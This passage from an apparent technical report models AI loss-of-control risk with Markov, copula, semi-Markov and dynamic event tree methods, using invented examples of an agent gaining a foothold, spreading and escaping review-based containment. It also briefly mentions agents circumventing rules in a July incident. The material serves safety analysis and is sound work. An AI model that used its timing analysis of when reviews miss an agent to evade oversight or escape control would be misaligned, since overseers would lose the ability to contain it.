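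*SafetyDrift* shows that leaving the type of task out of the state can make risk estimates misleading. In the pooled data, an agent at the mild level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with about 30% at the critical level. The mild level had the higher risk because its agents were more often working on communication tasks, where the chance of a violation from that level was 85%. In debugging and system administration, the chance was below 5% from any level. When Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate matrix to each type of task, higher levels carried higher risk, as expected.

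Their test also rejected the Markov property. The current level predicted the next one correctly 75% of the time, and adding the previous level raised this to 82%. This required a chain of 25 states, one for each pair of levels. The same step would turn the original 60 combinations into 3,600 states. The extra memory did not change how many violations their monitor caught in 72 test runs, so a simple chain can be good enough for this purpose even if the Markov property does not hold.

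The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. If each of ten agents can be in any of four states, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or more than a million. An analyst who assumes that the agents are interchangeable can record only how many are in each state, which reduces the total to 286. For the roughly 700 agents that joined the July attack, even this shortcut would leave about 58 million. Those agents also weren't interchangeable, since some coordinated the work of others.

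Computers can handle large matrices in which most entries are zero, but estimating the transition rates is harder. Murray and colleagues preferred a static network partly for this reason. Merging states can make the rates possible to estimate, but it also discards history that may affect what happens next.

### Dependent failures and copulas

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) compares two ways of representing failures that influence one another. It uses the example of a delivery company with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. All the numbers in the example are hypothetical.

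In the Markov version, each stage can be operational, in minor failure or in major failure, and a failure at one stage changes the transition probabilities at the next. Replacing people with AI also changes the transition probabilities. For example, it might make minor failures rarer but introduce a small chance of going straight from normal operation to major failure.

The other version uses a *copula*, a function that joins separate distributions into one without changing any of them. For three quantities with cumulative distributions $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$, a theorem by the mathematician Abe Sklar states that the joint distribution can be written as

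$$F(x_1,x_2,x_3) = C\big(F_1(x_1),F_2(x_2),F_3(x_3)\big),$$

where $C$ is the copula. To simulate a day, a computer draws three linked numbers between 0 and 1 and treats them as ranks. A rank of 0.9 for picking means a picking time longer than 90% of picking times. If the copula links the stages closely, a bad rank in one tends to come with a bad rank in another.

Dependence can make joint failures much more likely. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and are independent, both fail 1% of the time. Linking them with a Gaussian copula, which uses the dependence structure of the normal distribution, raises this to 3.2% at a correlation of 0.5. In the four-state example, a copula could link the recovery times in the foothold and spread states, so that a slow response in one would make a slow response in the other more likely.

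Perrier's two versions give opposite results for the average effect of AI. In the copula version, using AI at all three stages lowers the average total of cost or delay from 13.0 to 11.8, but raises the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. In the Markov version, the overall average rises from 39.6 to 43.9 and the average of the worst 5% rises from 130 to 211. The paper's conclusion that AI typically lowers the average therefore fits only the copula results.

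Those results also have a problem with units. The average of 13.0 is about the sum of the average forecast error (0%), picking time (10) and delivery time (3.1). If the program adds these quantities, a forecast that is 15% too low cancels out 15 units of delay. The AI forecaster's supposedly extreme errors also average only 3.7, although its ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10. The example shows how to set up the calculation, but its numbers are not evidence about AI.

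For an escape in stages, a Markov chain represents the order of events, and earlier events affect later ones only through the current state. A copula can link delays directly but doesn't itself represent the order of events, so it can't show whether the monitor failed before or after the agent spread. Perrier leaves two problems open, the amount of computation that large models require and the use of chains whose transition probabilities change over time. A company whose AI agents improve every few months would need a chain with changing probabilities.

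## Semi-Markov models and the shape of waiting times

In the Markov model, a foothold's hazards do not depend on its age. In a *semi-Markov model*, the next move still depends on the present state, but its hazard can also rise or fall with the time already spent in that state. If an agent has to map a network before it can spread, the hazard of spreading starts near zero and grows. If it instead tries a stolen password on every server at once, the hazard is high in the first minutes and low afterwards.

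*All Infections are Not Created Equal* (2021), which predicts attacks by computers already infected with malware, gives a practical reason to model the time between a warning and an attack. If an attack is likely within a minute of the warning, the best response may be to quarantine the computer immediately.

### The kernel and the first event

A Markov model has a rate matrix, and a semi-Markov model has a *transition kernel*. For a process that has just entered state $i$, the kernel gives the chance that it moves next to state $j$ and does so within a time $t$:

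$$K_{ij}(t) = P(X_{n+1}=j,\ \tau_{n+1}\le t \mid X_n=i),$$

where $X_n$ is the state after the $n$-th move and $\tau_{n+1}$ is the holding time before the next one. As $t$ grows, $K_{ij}(t)$ approaches the overall chance that the next move goes to $j$. These overall chances form the *embedded Markov chain*, which keeps the order of the states and leaves out the times.

In the foothold state of the invented four-state example, escalation and recovery each have a clock that starts when the foothold begins. Let $f_E(u)$ be the density of the escalation time, so that $f_E(u)\,du$ is the chance that escalation, if nothing interrupted it, would happen in a short slice of time $du$ at time $u$. It comes first only if recovery has not happened by then, which has probability $S_R(u)$. If the two times are independent, the chance that both conditions hold is the product. Adding up the slices gives

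$$K_{FS}(t) = \int_0^t f_E(u)\,S_R(u)\,du, \qquad P(\text{escalation first}) = \int_0^\infty f_E(u)\,S_R(u)\,du.$$

The integral works for any distribution of waiting times, and with constant hazards it reduces to the earlier 0.2/0.7, or 29%. The table keeps the average escalation time at five days and the average recovery time at two, and changes only how much each varies. An *exponential* time is one with a constant hazard. The last column leaves the rest of the four-state example unchanged.

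| Escalation time | Recovery time | Chance of escalation first | Chance of escalation within a day | Average holding time | Average time from contained to lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Exponential | 29% | 14% | 1.4 days | 1,430 days |
| Exponential | Always 2 days | 33% | 18% | 1.6 days | 1,240 days |
| Always 5 days | Exponential | 8% | 0% | 1.8 days | 4,970 days |
| Always 5 days | Always 2 days | 0% | 0% | 2 days | Never lost |

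If recovery always takes two days, escalation comes first when escalation takes less than two days, which has probability $1-e^{-0.4}$. The 8% in the third row is the earlier result for an escalation that always takes five days. If both times are fixed, the company always recovers three days before escalation would occur.

The second row may be surprising, because a response that always takes two days makes escalation slightly more likely than a variable response with the same average. Suppose that half of all recoveries are instant and half take four days. None of the footholds with instant recoveries escalate and 55% of those with slow ones do, so 27.5% escalate overall, compared with 33% when every recovery takes two days. When escalation times are exponential, a quick recovery lowers the chance of escalation by more than an equally slow one raises it. The opposite holds against an agent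 that always needs five days to escalate, because a variable response can take longer than that and a two-day response never does.

Averages alone therefore do not determine the risk. In an extreme case, nine out of ten escalations might take an hour and the tenth about 50 days. The average would still be five days, but if recovery always took two days, 90% of footholds would escalate first. An analyst needs the distribution of a security team's response times as well as the average.

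### Rising and falling hazards

Fixed and exponential times are only two of the possibilities. The *Weibull distribution* covers a wider range with one extra parameter. The chance that an event has not happened by time $t$ is

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k},$$

where $s$ sets the time scale and the shape $k$ determines how the hazard changes. The hazard rises with time if $k$ is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and is constant if it equals 1.

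Suppose recovery from the foothold state has a constant hazard and the average escalation time is still five days. With $k=2$, the hazard of escalation rises from 0.06 per day after one day to 0.63 after ten, and 16% of footholds escalate. With $k=0.5$, the hazard falls from 0.32 per day after one day to 0.1 after ten, and 51% escalate. Half of all escalations would then take less than 1.2 days if recovery never interrupted them, and a few very slow ones would keep the average at five days.

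To estimate the shape, an analyst needs individual waiting times, including the censored ones, and not just an average.

### A semi-Markov model of attacks on charging stations

Computer security offers several precedents. *Cyber Insurance Against Cyberattacks on Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (Acharya, Mieth and colleagues, 2021) used a semi-Markov model to price insurance for charging stations in Manhattan. A station starts in the *good* state and moves to *intrusion* when an attacker gets in. If the operator detects the attack, the station moves through *detection* and *containment* back to *good*. Otherwise it moves to *failure* and stops operating until the operator restores it. All waiting times follow Weibull distributions.

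In the intrusion state, either detection or failure can happen first. The time to detection has a shape of 1.93 and a scale of 16 hours, so its hazard rises. The time to failure has a shape of 0.7 and a scale of 400 hours, so its hazard falls. With these parameters, the first-event integral gives about a 9% chance that an intrusion ends in failure before anyone detects it. Exponential times with the same averages, 14 and 506 hours, would give only 2.7%. The difference in shape alone more than triples the risk, because a falling hazard puts many failures in the first hours, before detection becomes likely. Unfortunately, the time to failure is the only input that Acharya and colleagues mark as approximate. The others come from surveys and empirical studies.

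They report that a station spends 3.98% of its time in the failure state over the long run. A full cycle takes about 45 hours on average, and the 9% of cycles that include a failure each lose about 20 hours. But four of the five published holding times do not match the published Weibull parameters. For the good state, the parameters give an average of 16.7 hours, while the paper lists 9.1. Recalculating all the holding times from the parameters lowers the share of time in failure to 2.6%, well outside the paper's error margin of ±10%.

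The figure of 3.98% also depends on how often attackers get in. Acharya and colleagues lacked records about charging stations, so they used the time that attacks took to penetrate an information technology test bed. That measures how long an attack lasts once it has started, not how long a station goes between attacks. If a station suffered one intrusion a year, the same model would put it in the failure state about 0.02% of the time. The paper therefore offers a useful method but weak evidence about charging stations.

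Some semi-Markov models don't use the shape of the waiting times. *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance* (Tanha, Hashim and colleagues, 2012) models an electricity control centre with ten states, such as vulnerable, intruded and failed. The branch probabilities are assumed, and the only timing input is the average holding time in each state. To get the average time to a security failure, the model multiplies the expected number of visits to each state by the average length of a visit and sums over all states. This formula comes from *A method for modeling and quantifying the security attributes of intrusion tolerant systems* (Madan, Goševa-Popstojanova and colleagues, 2004). Given those inputs, the shape has no further effect on the average. But the branch probabilities depend on the shape, so an analyst who enters 29% or 8% for the foothold state has already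 made an assumption about how the waiting times vary.

*Intrusion process modeling for security quantification* (Almasizadeh and Abdollahi Azgomi, 2009) uses uniform distributions, under which every time between two limits is equally likely, for a race between the attacker's progress and detection. If the foothold example used uniform distributions of 0 to 10 days for escalation and 0 to 4 days for recovery, the averages would again be five and two days, and escalation would come first in 20% of cases.

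### Ord's half-life for AI agents

Researchers have too few records of AI agents escalating to tell whether the hazard rises or falls. They have much more data on agents failing at tasks. METR has run AI agents many thousands of times on tasks of varying length, mostly in software, and compares their success with how long the tasks take people. It defines an agent's 50% *time horizon* as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

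If an agent has a constant hazard of failure per minute of human working time, as Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is a half-life, and the chance of success at a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. This may be because long tasks consist of many steps, and failing any step means failing the whole task.

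The hypothesis predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 32% of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in METR's data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

People did not fit the pattern as well. They succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then predict about 6% success on twelve-hour tasks, but people succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the graph combined people of different ability, which could produce the same effect even if each person had a constant hazard. In a footnote, he warned that combining tasks of different difficulty could distort the curves for AI agents in the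 same way.

### The Weibull fits and Ord's revision

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The estimated shape parameter was below 1 for every AI model and for people, which suggests that the hazard falls as a task goes on. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their shape parameters were not clearly different from those of smaller models.

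The following table shows what these shapes would mean for someone, or some agent, with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Task length | Constant hazard ($k=1$) | Typical AI fit ($k=0.6$) | Human fit ($k=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower shape parameter improves success on tasks longer than the horizon and reduces it on shorter ones. The effect is largest when tasks require high reliability. With a constant hazard, this agent could complete tasks of up to 52 seconds with 99% success, but with a shape parameter of 0.6 the maximum would be about three seconds.

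Ord gave up the constant hazard mainly because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1. However, the data do not favour the Weibull curve over METR's log-logistic curve, which shows an S-shaped decline when plotted against the logarithm of task length. Hamilton found that each curve was the better fit for seven AI models. The curves agree in the middle, where most of the information is, but differ at the ends. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic value, and he considers such horizons deeply uncertain.

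Hamilton was also cautious about the shape itself. He had limited data for estimating two related parameters, especially for older models that failed almost immediately. In METR's data, longer tasks are also usually harder, so a curve over task length mixes the effect of working longer with the effect of facing a harder problem.

### What repeated runs can show

Mixing easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard appear to fall, as in the earlier example of escapes from flawed environments. Zhao proved in November 2026 that, for this reason, success curves across tasks cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard, but a Weibull fit across tasks gave a shape parameter of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's values for the leading AI models.

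Zhao's model gives all tasks the same pattern of hazard over time, multiplied by a difficulty factor that varies from task to task. If the curve across tasks is Weibull with a shape of 0.6, the shape within each task could be 0.6 or any higher number. The fit therefore rules out only hazards that fall more steeply than that, and the hazard within a task could still be constant or rising. Data from more tasks would not narrow the range, because all of these shapes can produce exactly the same curve across tasks.

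Running each task twice can distinguish them. Write an agent's chance of success at a task as $e^{-A}$, where $A$ is the total hazard over the task. If the two runs are independent, both succeed with probability

$$e^{-A}\times e^{-A} = e^{-2A},$$

which is the chance of a single success at an equally difficult task with twice the total hazard. If the hazard is constant, that task is twice as long. Two successes at one-hour tasks should then be as common as one success at two-hour tasks. If the hazard rises with a shape of 2, the total grows with the square of the length, so the matching length is only 85 minutes. If it falls with a shape of 0.5, the matching length is four hours.

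In one of Zhao's examples, an agent succeeds at half of all tasks of a certain length, and three different hazards produce the same success curve. Both attempts in a pair succeed 33% of the time if the hazard falls (shape parameter 0.8), 36% if it is constant, and 43% if it rises (shape parameter 2).

Zhao applied the method to two public sets of METR's runs, TH1.0 and the newer TH1.1. The table counts the leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) whose 95% intervals contained only values that imply a rising hazard.

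| Runs included | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed people on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Using pairs from different batches, GPT-5 was as likely to succeed at two one-hour tasks as at a single task of about 74 minutes in TH1.0 and 82 minutes in TH1.1. A constant hazard predicts 120 minutes in both. No model's interval lay entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard.

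Pairs from different batches are more trustworthy, because runs that start together may share a server fault, and any such link makes the hazard seem to rise. On these pairs, the two data sets differ more for tasks with measured human times than for tasks whose times METR had to estimate. The evidence for a rising hazard in TH1.1 thus depends partly on how METR obtained the task lengths. The data sets also share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. Zhao did not correct for the large number of intervals.

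The method also relies on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. It assumes that the spread of difficulty, relative to task length, is the same for short and long tasks, and that the success curve is log-logistic. The result can be interpreted as a change during a task only if a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. Otherwise, it could simply mean that difficulty for AI agents grows faster than human working time. Zhao suggests testing agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths.

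Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation, and reports checking the proofs personally. Readers can check the relation between one run and two themselves, since it takes one line of algebra. The negative result is more secure because it does not depend on METR's data. Ord's original hypothesis remains possible for many models if the constant hazard can differ between tasks.

### Why these shapes do not belong in the foothold state

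All of these are hazards of failing a task, measured in human working time, rather than hazards of escalation or detection. If an agent does an hour of human work in six minutes, a half-life of one hour lasts six minutes in real time, and the ratio varies between tasks. Failure also has no fixed relation to escalation. An agent that fails to break into a second server has not escalated, but one that fails at its assigned task may start looking for a way around the rules, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Hamilton's 0.6 is therefore not an estimate of the shape of the escalation time.

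Zhao's statistical argument does carry over, because incident records also combine easy and hard cases. Suppose, as an invented example, that escalation takes one day on average at half of all companies and nine days at the other half, with a constant hazard at each company. The overall average is five days, and the pooled hazard falls over time from 0.56 per day towards 0.11. With recovery at the usual 0.5 per day, 42% of first footholds escalate. A semi-Markov model fitted to the pooled escalation times would give this figure correctly. But a company whose first foothold escalated is probably one where escalation is fast, and its next foothold has a 56% chance of escalating. The model would still give 42%, because it treats every foothold as a new draw from the same distribution. An analyst would need records of several footholds at the same company to notice the error, just as Zhao needed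 several runs of the same task.

### What the model discards when the state changes

A semi-Markov model tracks the time spent in the current state, but resets that time to zero whenever the state changes. In the equation that defines the charging-station model, what happens next depends only on the current state, not on earlier states or the time spent in them. A semi-Markov model therefore also loses the progress of a partly finished investigation when the state changes.

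Suppose that investigators in the four-state example always need two days from the start of a foothold to remove the agent, even if it has spread. The two escalation hazards stay at 0.2 and 0.1 per day. If the agent spreads after a day and a half, the investigators need only another half day. Under these assumptions, the overall chance that a foothold ends in loss is 3.3%. A semi-Markov model with a two-day recovery time in each state would start a new two-day investigation when the agent spreads, and would give 6.0%, nearly twice the correct figure.

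The same reset can make the model too optimistic. In the model, an agent that mapped the network while in the foothold state would get no benefit from that work in the spread state. But an investigation does sometimes start again with little carried over, as OpenAI's did when it rebuilt its package server in July.

An analyst can keep the investigation in the model by adding its age to the state. If half-day steps are precise enough, the spread state splits into four versions, with the investigation ranging from just begun to almost finished. If several clocks run at once, such as one for each team of responders, the model needs a version of the state for every combination of clock readings.

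## A dynamic event tree for a staged escalation

*Dynamic event trees in accident sequence analysis* (Acosta and Siu, 1993) defines a *dynamic event tree* as an event tree in which branchings can occur at different points in time. The tree follows each possible history from beginning to end and tracks every clock along the way, so it needs no separate states for different clock readings. Nuclear engineers use such trees to study reactor accidents.

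In an ordinary event tree, the analyst decides the order of events in advance, whereas in a dynamic one a program works it out from a model of the system (Hejase, Kurt and colleagues, 2018, *The Backtracking Process Algorithm*). A dynamic tree also helps when a system enters and leaves the same state several times, as an agent does when it loses one foothold and gains another. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic Event Tree Branching* notes that ordinary trees have difficulty with such systems.

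### How a simulator grows the tree

A simulator, such as a program that calculates pressures and temperatures in a reactor, runs from the first event until a branching rule applies, for example when a pump has to start. A second program then makes one copy of the simulation for each possible outcome and gives each copy a probability. In one copy the pump starts and in the other it doesn't. Both resume from the same saved moment and run until the next rule applies.

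The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities at its branchings:

$$P(\text{path}) = \prod_k P(\text{outcome}_k \mid \text{everything earlier on the path}).$$

An ordinary event tree multiplies branch probabilities in the same way, but in a dynamic event tree the simulator keeps the full history, so each probability can depend on how hot the reactor is by then or how long the crew has been working.

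Acosta and Siu list five choices that define a particular tree. The table compares their model of a burst tube in a reactor's steam generator with the invented AI example below.

| Choice | Reactor model | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| What can differ between branches | Safety equipment, the crew's diagnosis and its planned actions | Whether the agent has spread and whether reviewers contain it |
| What the probabilities can depend on | All of these, plus pressures, temperatures and water levels | The agent's stage |
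| When to branch | Every 30 seconds, if something can change | On review days and on day 2 |
| When to stop or merge branches | At defined end states, below a cut-off, or when two branches are nearly identical | When the agent is contained or lost |
| How to calculate | A simple physical model, failure data and expert judgement | Fixed, invented probabilities |

The program abandons a branch when its probability falls below the *cut-off*. Acosta and Siu set this cut-off between one in a million and one in 10,000 in the runs that included operator errors. Even a low cut-off can cause problems, because 10,000 abandoned branches with a probability of one in a million each would add up to 1%.

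### A cyberattack on a hypothetical reactor

In *A Dynamic Assessment of an Interfacing System Loss of Coolant Accident*, Jankovsky, Denman and Aldemir applied the method to a cyberattack on a hypothetical pressurised water reactor. Two valves in a row separate the water around the core, which is at 15.5 megapascals, from a cooling system that normally operates at no more than 2 megapascals. While the reactor is at full power, compromised controllers open both valves and hold them open. If a pipe or heat exchanger bursts, radioactive water floods the auxiliary building. Staff then have to cross that building to override a controller and close one of the valves.

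| When the tree branches | What is uncertain | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Both valves have opened | The pressure that the pipe and the heat exchanger's tubes and shell can withstand | Two sampled values for each |
| Something bursts | Whether the doors of two rooms are closed | 90% closed, 10% open |
| A door is closed | The water level at which it gives way | 4 or 6 feet, equally likely |
| 6 minutes after the attack | Whether operators open relief valves to lower the pressure | They try, or take no action |
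| 16 minutes after the attack | Whether operators can shut off a leaking water tank from the control room | The valve fails to close once in 1,000 attempts |
| Staff start work outside the control room | How long the work takes | Sampled from a distribution of times |

The rules interact through the simulator. Staff cannot safely work in a room with more than an inch of water, so a burst door in one place can delay a repair in another.

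The tree had 31,000 branches, which formed 26,000 different sequences, and took four days to run on a small computing cluster. Given the attack, the probability of damage to the reactor core was 2.9 in a million. Jankovsky and colleagues report no probability cut-off for dropping unlikely branches. A cut-off of 1 in 100,000 would have removed every sequence that ended in core damage. A cut-off could also remove the worst outcomes from a model of loss of control, because they may lie on the least likely branches.

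Jankovsky and colleagues measured harm by the amount of hydrogen produced, which indicates damage to the fuel. They found that leaving the pump room door open was less harmful than closing a door that gave way at four feet of water. Their explanation is that an open door lets the water out early but also lets it reach more drains, whereas a weak door holds the water back until it gives way, and the water then floods the whole floor. Doors that could withstand six feet never burst and led to very little hydrogen. The paper's figures imply that the weak door led to either 29 or 141 times as much hydrogen as an open one, depending on the comparison used, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A static tree that branched only on whether the door kept the water in would put the open door and the burst door on the same branch.

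A second finding, that a late success can be worse than failure, is harder to believe. Compared with a failed attempt to isolate a burst heat exchanger, success after 393 seconds reduced hydrogen production to almost nothing, but success after 1,050 seconds increased it by a factor of 2.6 × 10²¹. Jankovsky and colleagues leave the cause to further study, yet suggest that such results could help operators decide when to give up on a task. The increase does not fit their average for all successful isolations, which was 27% of the hydrogen produced after a failed attempt. Both figures can be right only if late isolations made up about one in 10²² of the successes, so an error in the calculation seems more likely than a real effect. A late response could in principle be worse than none, but this study is poor evidence for it.

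### Two paths from one foothold

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent gains a foothold on day 0. It has a 30% chance of spreading on day 2 and otherwise spreads on day 5. If nobody contains it, people lose control four days after it spreads. Reviews take place on days 1, 4 and 7. Each review has a 40% chance of containing the agent before it spreads and a 60% chance afterwards, because an agent that has spread leaves more traces. The four-state example instead assumed that recovery is slower after the agent spreads.

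The simulator here only tracks the date. It runs to day 1 and branches on the review, then runs to day 2 and branches on whether the agent spreads, and so on. Each percentage below is the probability of reaching that point from the foothold.

```
Day 0: foothold, 100%
Day 1: review
├── contained, 40%
└── missed, 60%
    Day 2: does the agent spread?
    ├── yes, 18% (fast path)
    │   Day 4: review
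    │   ├── contained, 10.8%
    │   └── missed, 7.2%
    │       Day 6: LOST, 7.2%
    └── no, 42% (slow path)
        Day 4: review
        ├── contained, 16.8%
        └── missed, 25.2%
            Day 5: spread
            Day 7: review
            ├── contained, 15.1%
            └── missed, 10.1%
                Day 9: LOST, 10.1%
```

A fast agent faces one review before it spreads and one afterwards, so its chance of escaping both is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. A slow agent faces two reviews before it spreads and one afterwards, so its chance of escaping all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 14.4%. The overall chance of loss, weighted by how often each path occurs, is 17.3%.

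A static tree with a single fixed order of events could represent only one of these histories. If the analyst chose the slow one, the tree would give every agent three reviews and a 14.4% chance of loss, even though a fast agent's third review would come on day 7, the day after people lost control. The analyst could correct this by adding a fork for fast and slow agents. That is easy with two paths, but in the reactor study the program worked out the order of events for 26,000 paths.

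The dynamic figure is higher than the static one here, but it can also be lower. Acosta and Siu's dynamic tree gave a probability of about 0.5 in a million that one emergency cooling method would fail after a burst tube, while a conventional study of the Seabrook nuclear plant gave 22 in a million. Acosta and Siu attribute such differences to recovery actions that their model included and conventional studies may leave out, but they warn that the two analyses differ too much in scope for a precise comparison.

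The AI example also shows how a cut-off can understate the risk. If the program abandoned every branch with a probability below 8%, it would drop the fast path after the second missed review and report a 10.1% chance of loss. An analyst who recorded the abandoned 7.2% would know that the true figure lay between 10.1% and 17.3%.

Suppose the company can add one more review. A review on day 3 would catch some fast agents after they had spread and some slow ones before they spread, and would lower the overall chance of loss to 8.9%. Holding the review on a different day would change that chance.

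| Time of the extra review | Fast agent's stage | Slow agent's stage | Overall chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 2 | Foothold | Foothold | 10.4% |
| Day 3 | Spread | Foothold | 8.9% |
| Between days 5 and 6 | Spread | Spread | 6.9% |
| Day 8 | Lost | Spread | 11.2% |

The best time for the extra review is just before the fast agents are lost, when all the remaining agents have spread and are easier to find. This assumes that spread makes containment easier. If the two review probabilities were swapped, the best time would be before day 2, and a review then would lower the chance of loss from 13.9% to 5.6%. The example also ignores any damage the agent does before reviewers contain it, and that damage would be another reason to hold the review early.

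### Time available and time needed

A fixed probability of 0.6 is the same whether reviewers have two days left or two minutes. *Human reliability analysis* estimates how likely people are to carry out a necessary action correctly and in time. For an action with a deadline, analysts compare the *time available* (the length of the intervention window) with the *time needed* to notice a sign of trouble, understand it, decide what to do and do it. If the two times are independent, the first-event integral from the semi-Markov model gives the chance of being too late, with the time available as the escalation time and the time needed as the recovery time. In a dynamic event tree, the simulator supplies the time available on each path, so the analyst only has to estimate the time needed.

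The reactor study set the time needed to shut off the leaking tank at 16 minutes, which is how long operators from the Surry nuclear plant took in a simulated accident. For work outside the control room, it used a distribution of times from earlier research on reactor crews and added a minimum of almost six minutes for unavoidable delays, such as putting on protective equipment and moving through the building. AI companies could collect similar data by running unannounced drills and timing how long staff take to revoke an agent's access.

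In the AI example, suppose 0.4 and 0.6 are now the chances that reviewers notice the agent. Containing it then takes a random time with a constant hazard, and the agent keeps escalating in the meantime. On day 4, reviewers who notice a fast agent have two days left, while those who notice a slow one have five. If containment takes two days on average, 37% of responses will be too late for the fast agent and 8% for the slow one.

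| Average time to contain a noticed agent | Loss on the fast path | Loss on the slow path | Overall chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 14.4% | 17.3% |
| 1 day | 29% | 17% | 21% |
| 2 days | 41% | 25% | 30% |

In all three rows, the reviews take place on the same days and the reviewers are equally likely to notice the agent. A company that measured only how often its reviewers notice a problem would therefore see no difference between the rows.

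People's earlier conclusions also affect what they do next. In Acosta and Siu's model, operators may mistake the burst tube for a small leak elsewhere, and the probabilities partly account for *confirmation bias*, the tendency to keep a first diagnosis despite contrary evidence. When a radiation monitor was out of order in the model, the accident was harder to recognise, so the crew's chance of cooling and depressurising the reactor fell from 99% to 91%.

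The AI example assumes that a review's chance of containing the agent doesn't depend on earlier misses. Suppose instead that after reviewers miss an agent, each later review is half as likely to contain it, because they have already judged its activity normal. The chance of loss rises to 42% on the fast path and 34% on the slow one. Overall it is 36%, more than double the original figure, even though the first review is as likely to contain the agent as before.

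Such probabilities are difficult to estimate even for reactors. Acosta and Siu consulted a training instructor and an expert in human reliability, then translated verbal judgements into numbers, such as 0.3 for "unlikely" and 0.1 for "very unlikely". They considered this adequate for demonstrating the method, but noted that well-accepted estimates did not yet exist.

People can also make an accident worse. Siu points out that operators did so in all three major nuclear accidents. At Three Mile Island they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, at Chernobyl they disabled an automatic shutdown signal, and at Fukushima they isolated a cooling system that needed no power. He calls the treatment of such *errors of commission* one of the great challenges for human reliability analysis. In the AI example, reviews either contain the agent or change nothing. A more realistic tree would need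 a third outcome, in which reviewers unknowingly help the agent, perhaps by restoring a server from a backup that contains its instructions.

### Thousands of sequences

Each two-way branching that occurs once on every path doubles the number of endings, so ten branchings give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Acosta and Siu calculated that their reactor model could move to any of about 96 million states at each 30-second step. They reduced the whole problem to roughly 200 scenarios by assuming, among other things, that equipment fails only when it has to start, that crews mostly follow written procedures and that nearly all instruments work. Each assumption shrinks the tree by excluding some accidents.

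They also merged branches with the same equipment and crew states if the pressures and temperatures were close enough. Merging works only if the differences the analyst ignores don't affect what happens next. If they had merged branches based on equipment states alone, the result would have been much like an ordinary event tree, because it would have lost all information about timing and the crew.

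Another option is to search backwards. Hejase and colleagues, who study autonomous vehicles, start from an unwanted event and trace the paths that could lead to it, keeping only those above a chosen probability. In the AI example, the search would start at "lost" and skip the branches that end in containment. The method relies on the Markov property.

A completed tree is also hard to read. Jankovsky, Denman and Aldemir's *Conditional Tree Reduction in the ADAPT Framework* describes a tool that keeps only the paths that meet a chosen condition. Selecting the paths on which the pressure fell below 8 megapascals within the first hour reduced a small reactor tree from 120 endings to 24. For an AI incident, an analyst might select every path on which an alert came before the spread but containment came after it. The tool helps only if the analyst already has a question in mind.

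Picoco and Rychkov (2024), in *Bridging the gap between Static and Dynamic Probabilistic Assessment*, summarise sequences for the French electricity company EDF. Their sequences come from Monte Carlo simulation, but reading them poses the same problem. They first remove routine events, leaving only failures. Then they group sequences in which the same failures occurred in the same order, and record the earliest, average and latest time of each failure. Finally, they ignore the order so that they can compare the groups with fault tree results.

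They warn against simplifying the groups any further. In one of their examples, two emergency generators fail and the core melts. In another, the core melts after the same generators and a pump fail. Fault-tree logic would discard the second case as redundant, since the generator failures alone seem enough to cause a meltdown. But in the first case, the generators fail so early that the batteries are empty when the pump has to start. In the second, the batteries still have power, and the core would have survived if the pump had worked.

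An analyst could make the same mistake in the AI example. Loss follows two missed reviews on the fast path but three on the slow path. If the analyst discarded the third miss as redundant, the summary would imply that missing the first two reviews always leads to loss, which would hide the value of the review on day 7.

A more basic difficulty for AI is building the simulator, because no laws comparable to the physics of heat and water describe how an AI agent moves through a network. Reactor analysts can start from that physics, but their simulations are still uncertain. *Contribution Analysis of Uncertainty Parameters in MAAP5 Dynamic Event Tree Simulation* (Kinoshita, 2026) notes that programs for simulating severe accidents contain significant uncertainty about the physical processes.

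Evaluators could use real agents in an isolated copy of the network. The program that Jankovsky and colleagues used needs a simulator that can stop when a rule applies, report which rule it was, and restart from that point with changed settings. A test environment that saved the network and the agent's record of its work could in principle do all three. Evaluators could then rerun the test from the same moment with and without a successful review. They would have to repeat every branch many times because an agent may act differently each time. The results would apply only if agents behaved in the test as they do in ordinary use.

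### Feedback and the slow decay of oversight

Systems theorists object to treating accidents as chains of events. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes an organisation as a set of control loops, in which people act on a system, receive feedback and adjust what they do. An accident can happen even when every part behaves as intended, because the parts interact in a way nobody allowed for. An event tree that only models whether each safeguard works cannot represent such an accident.

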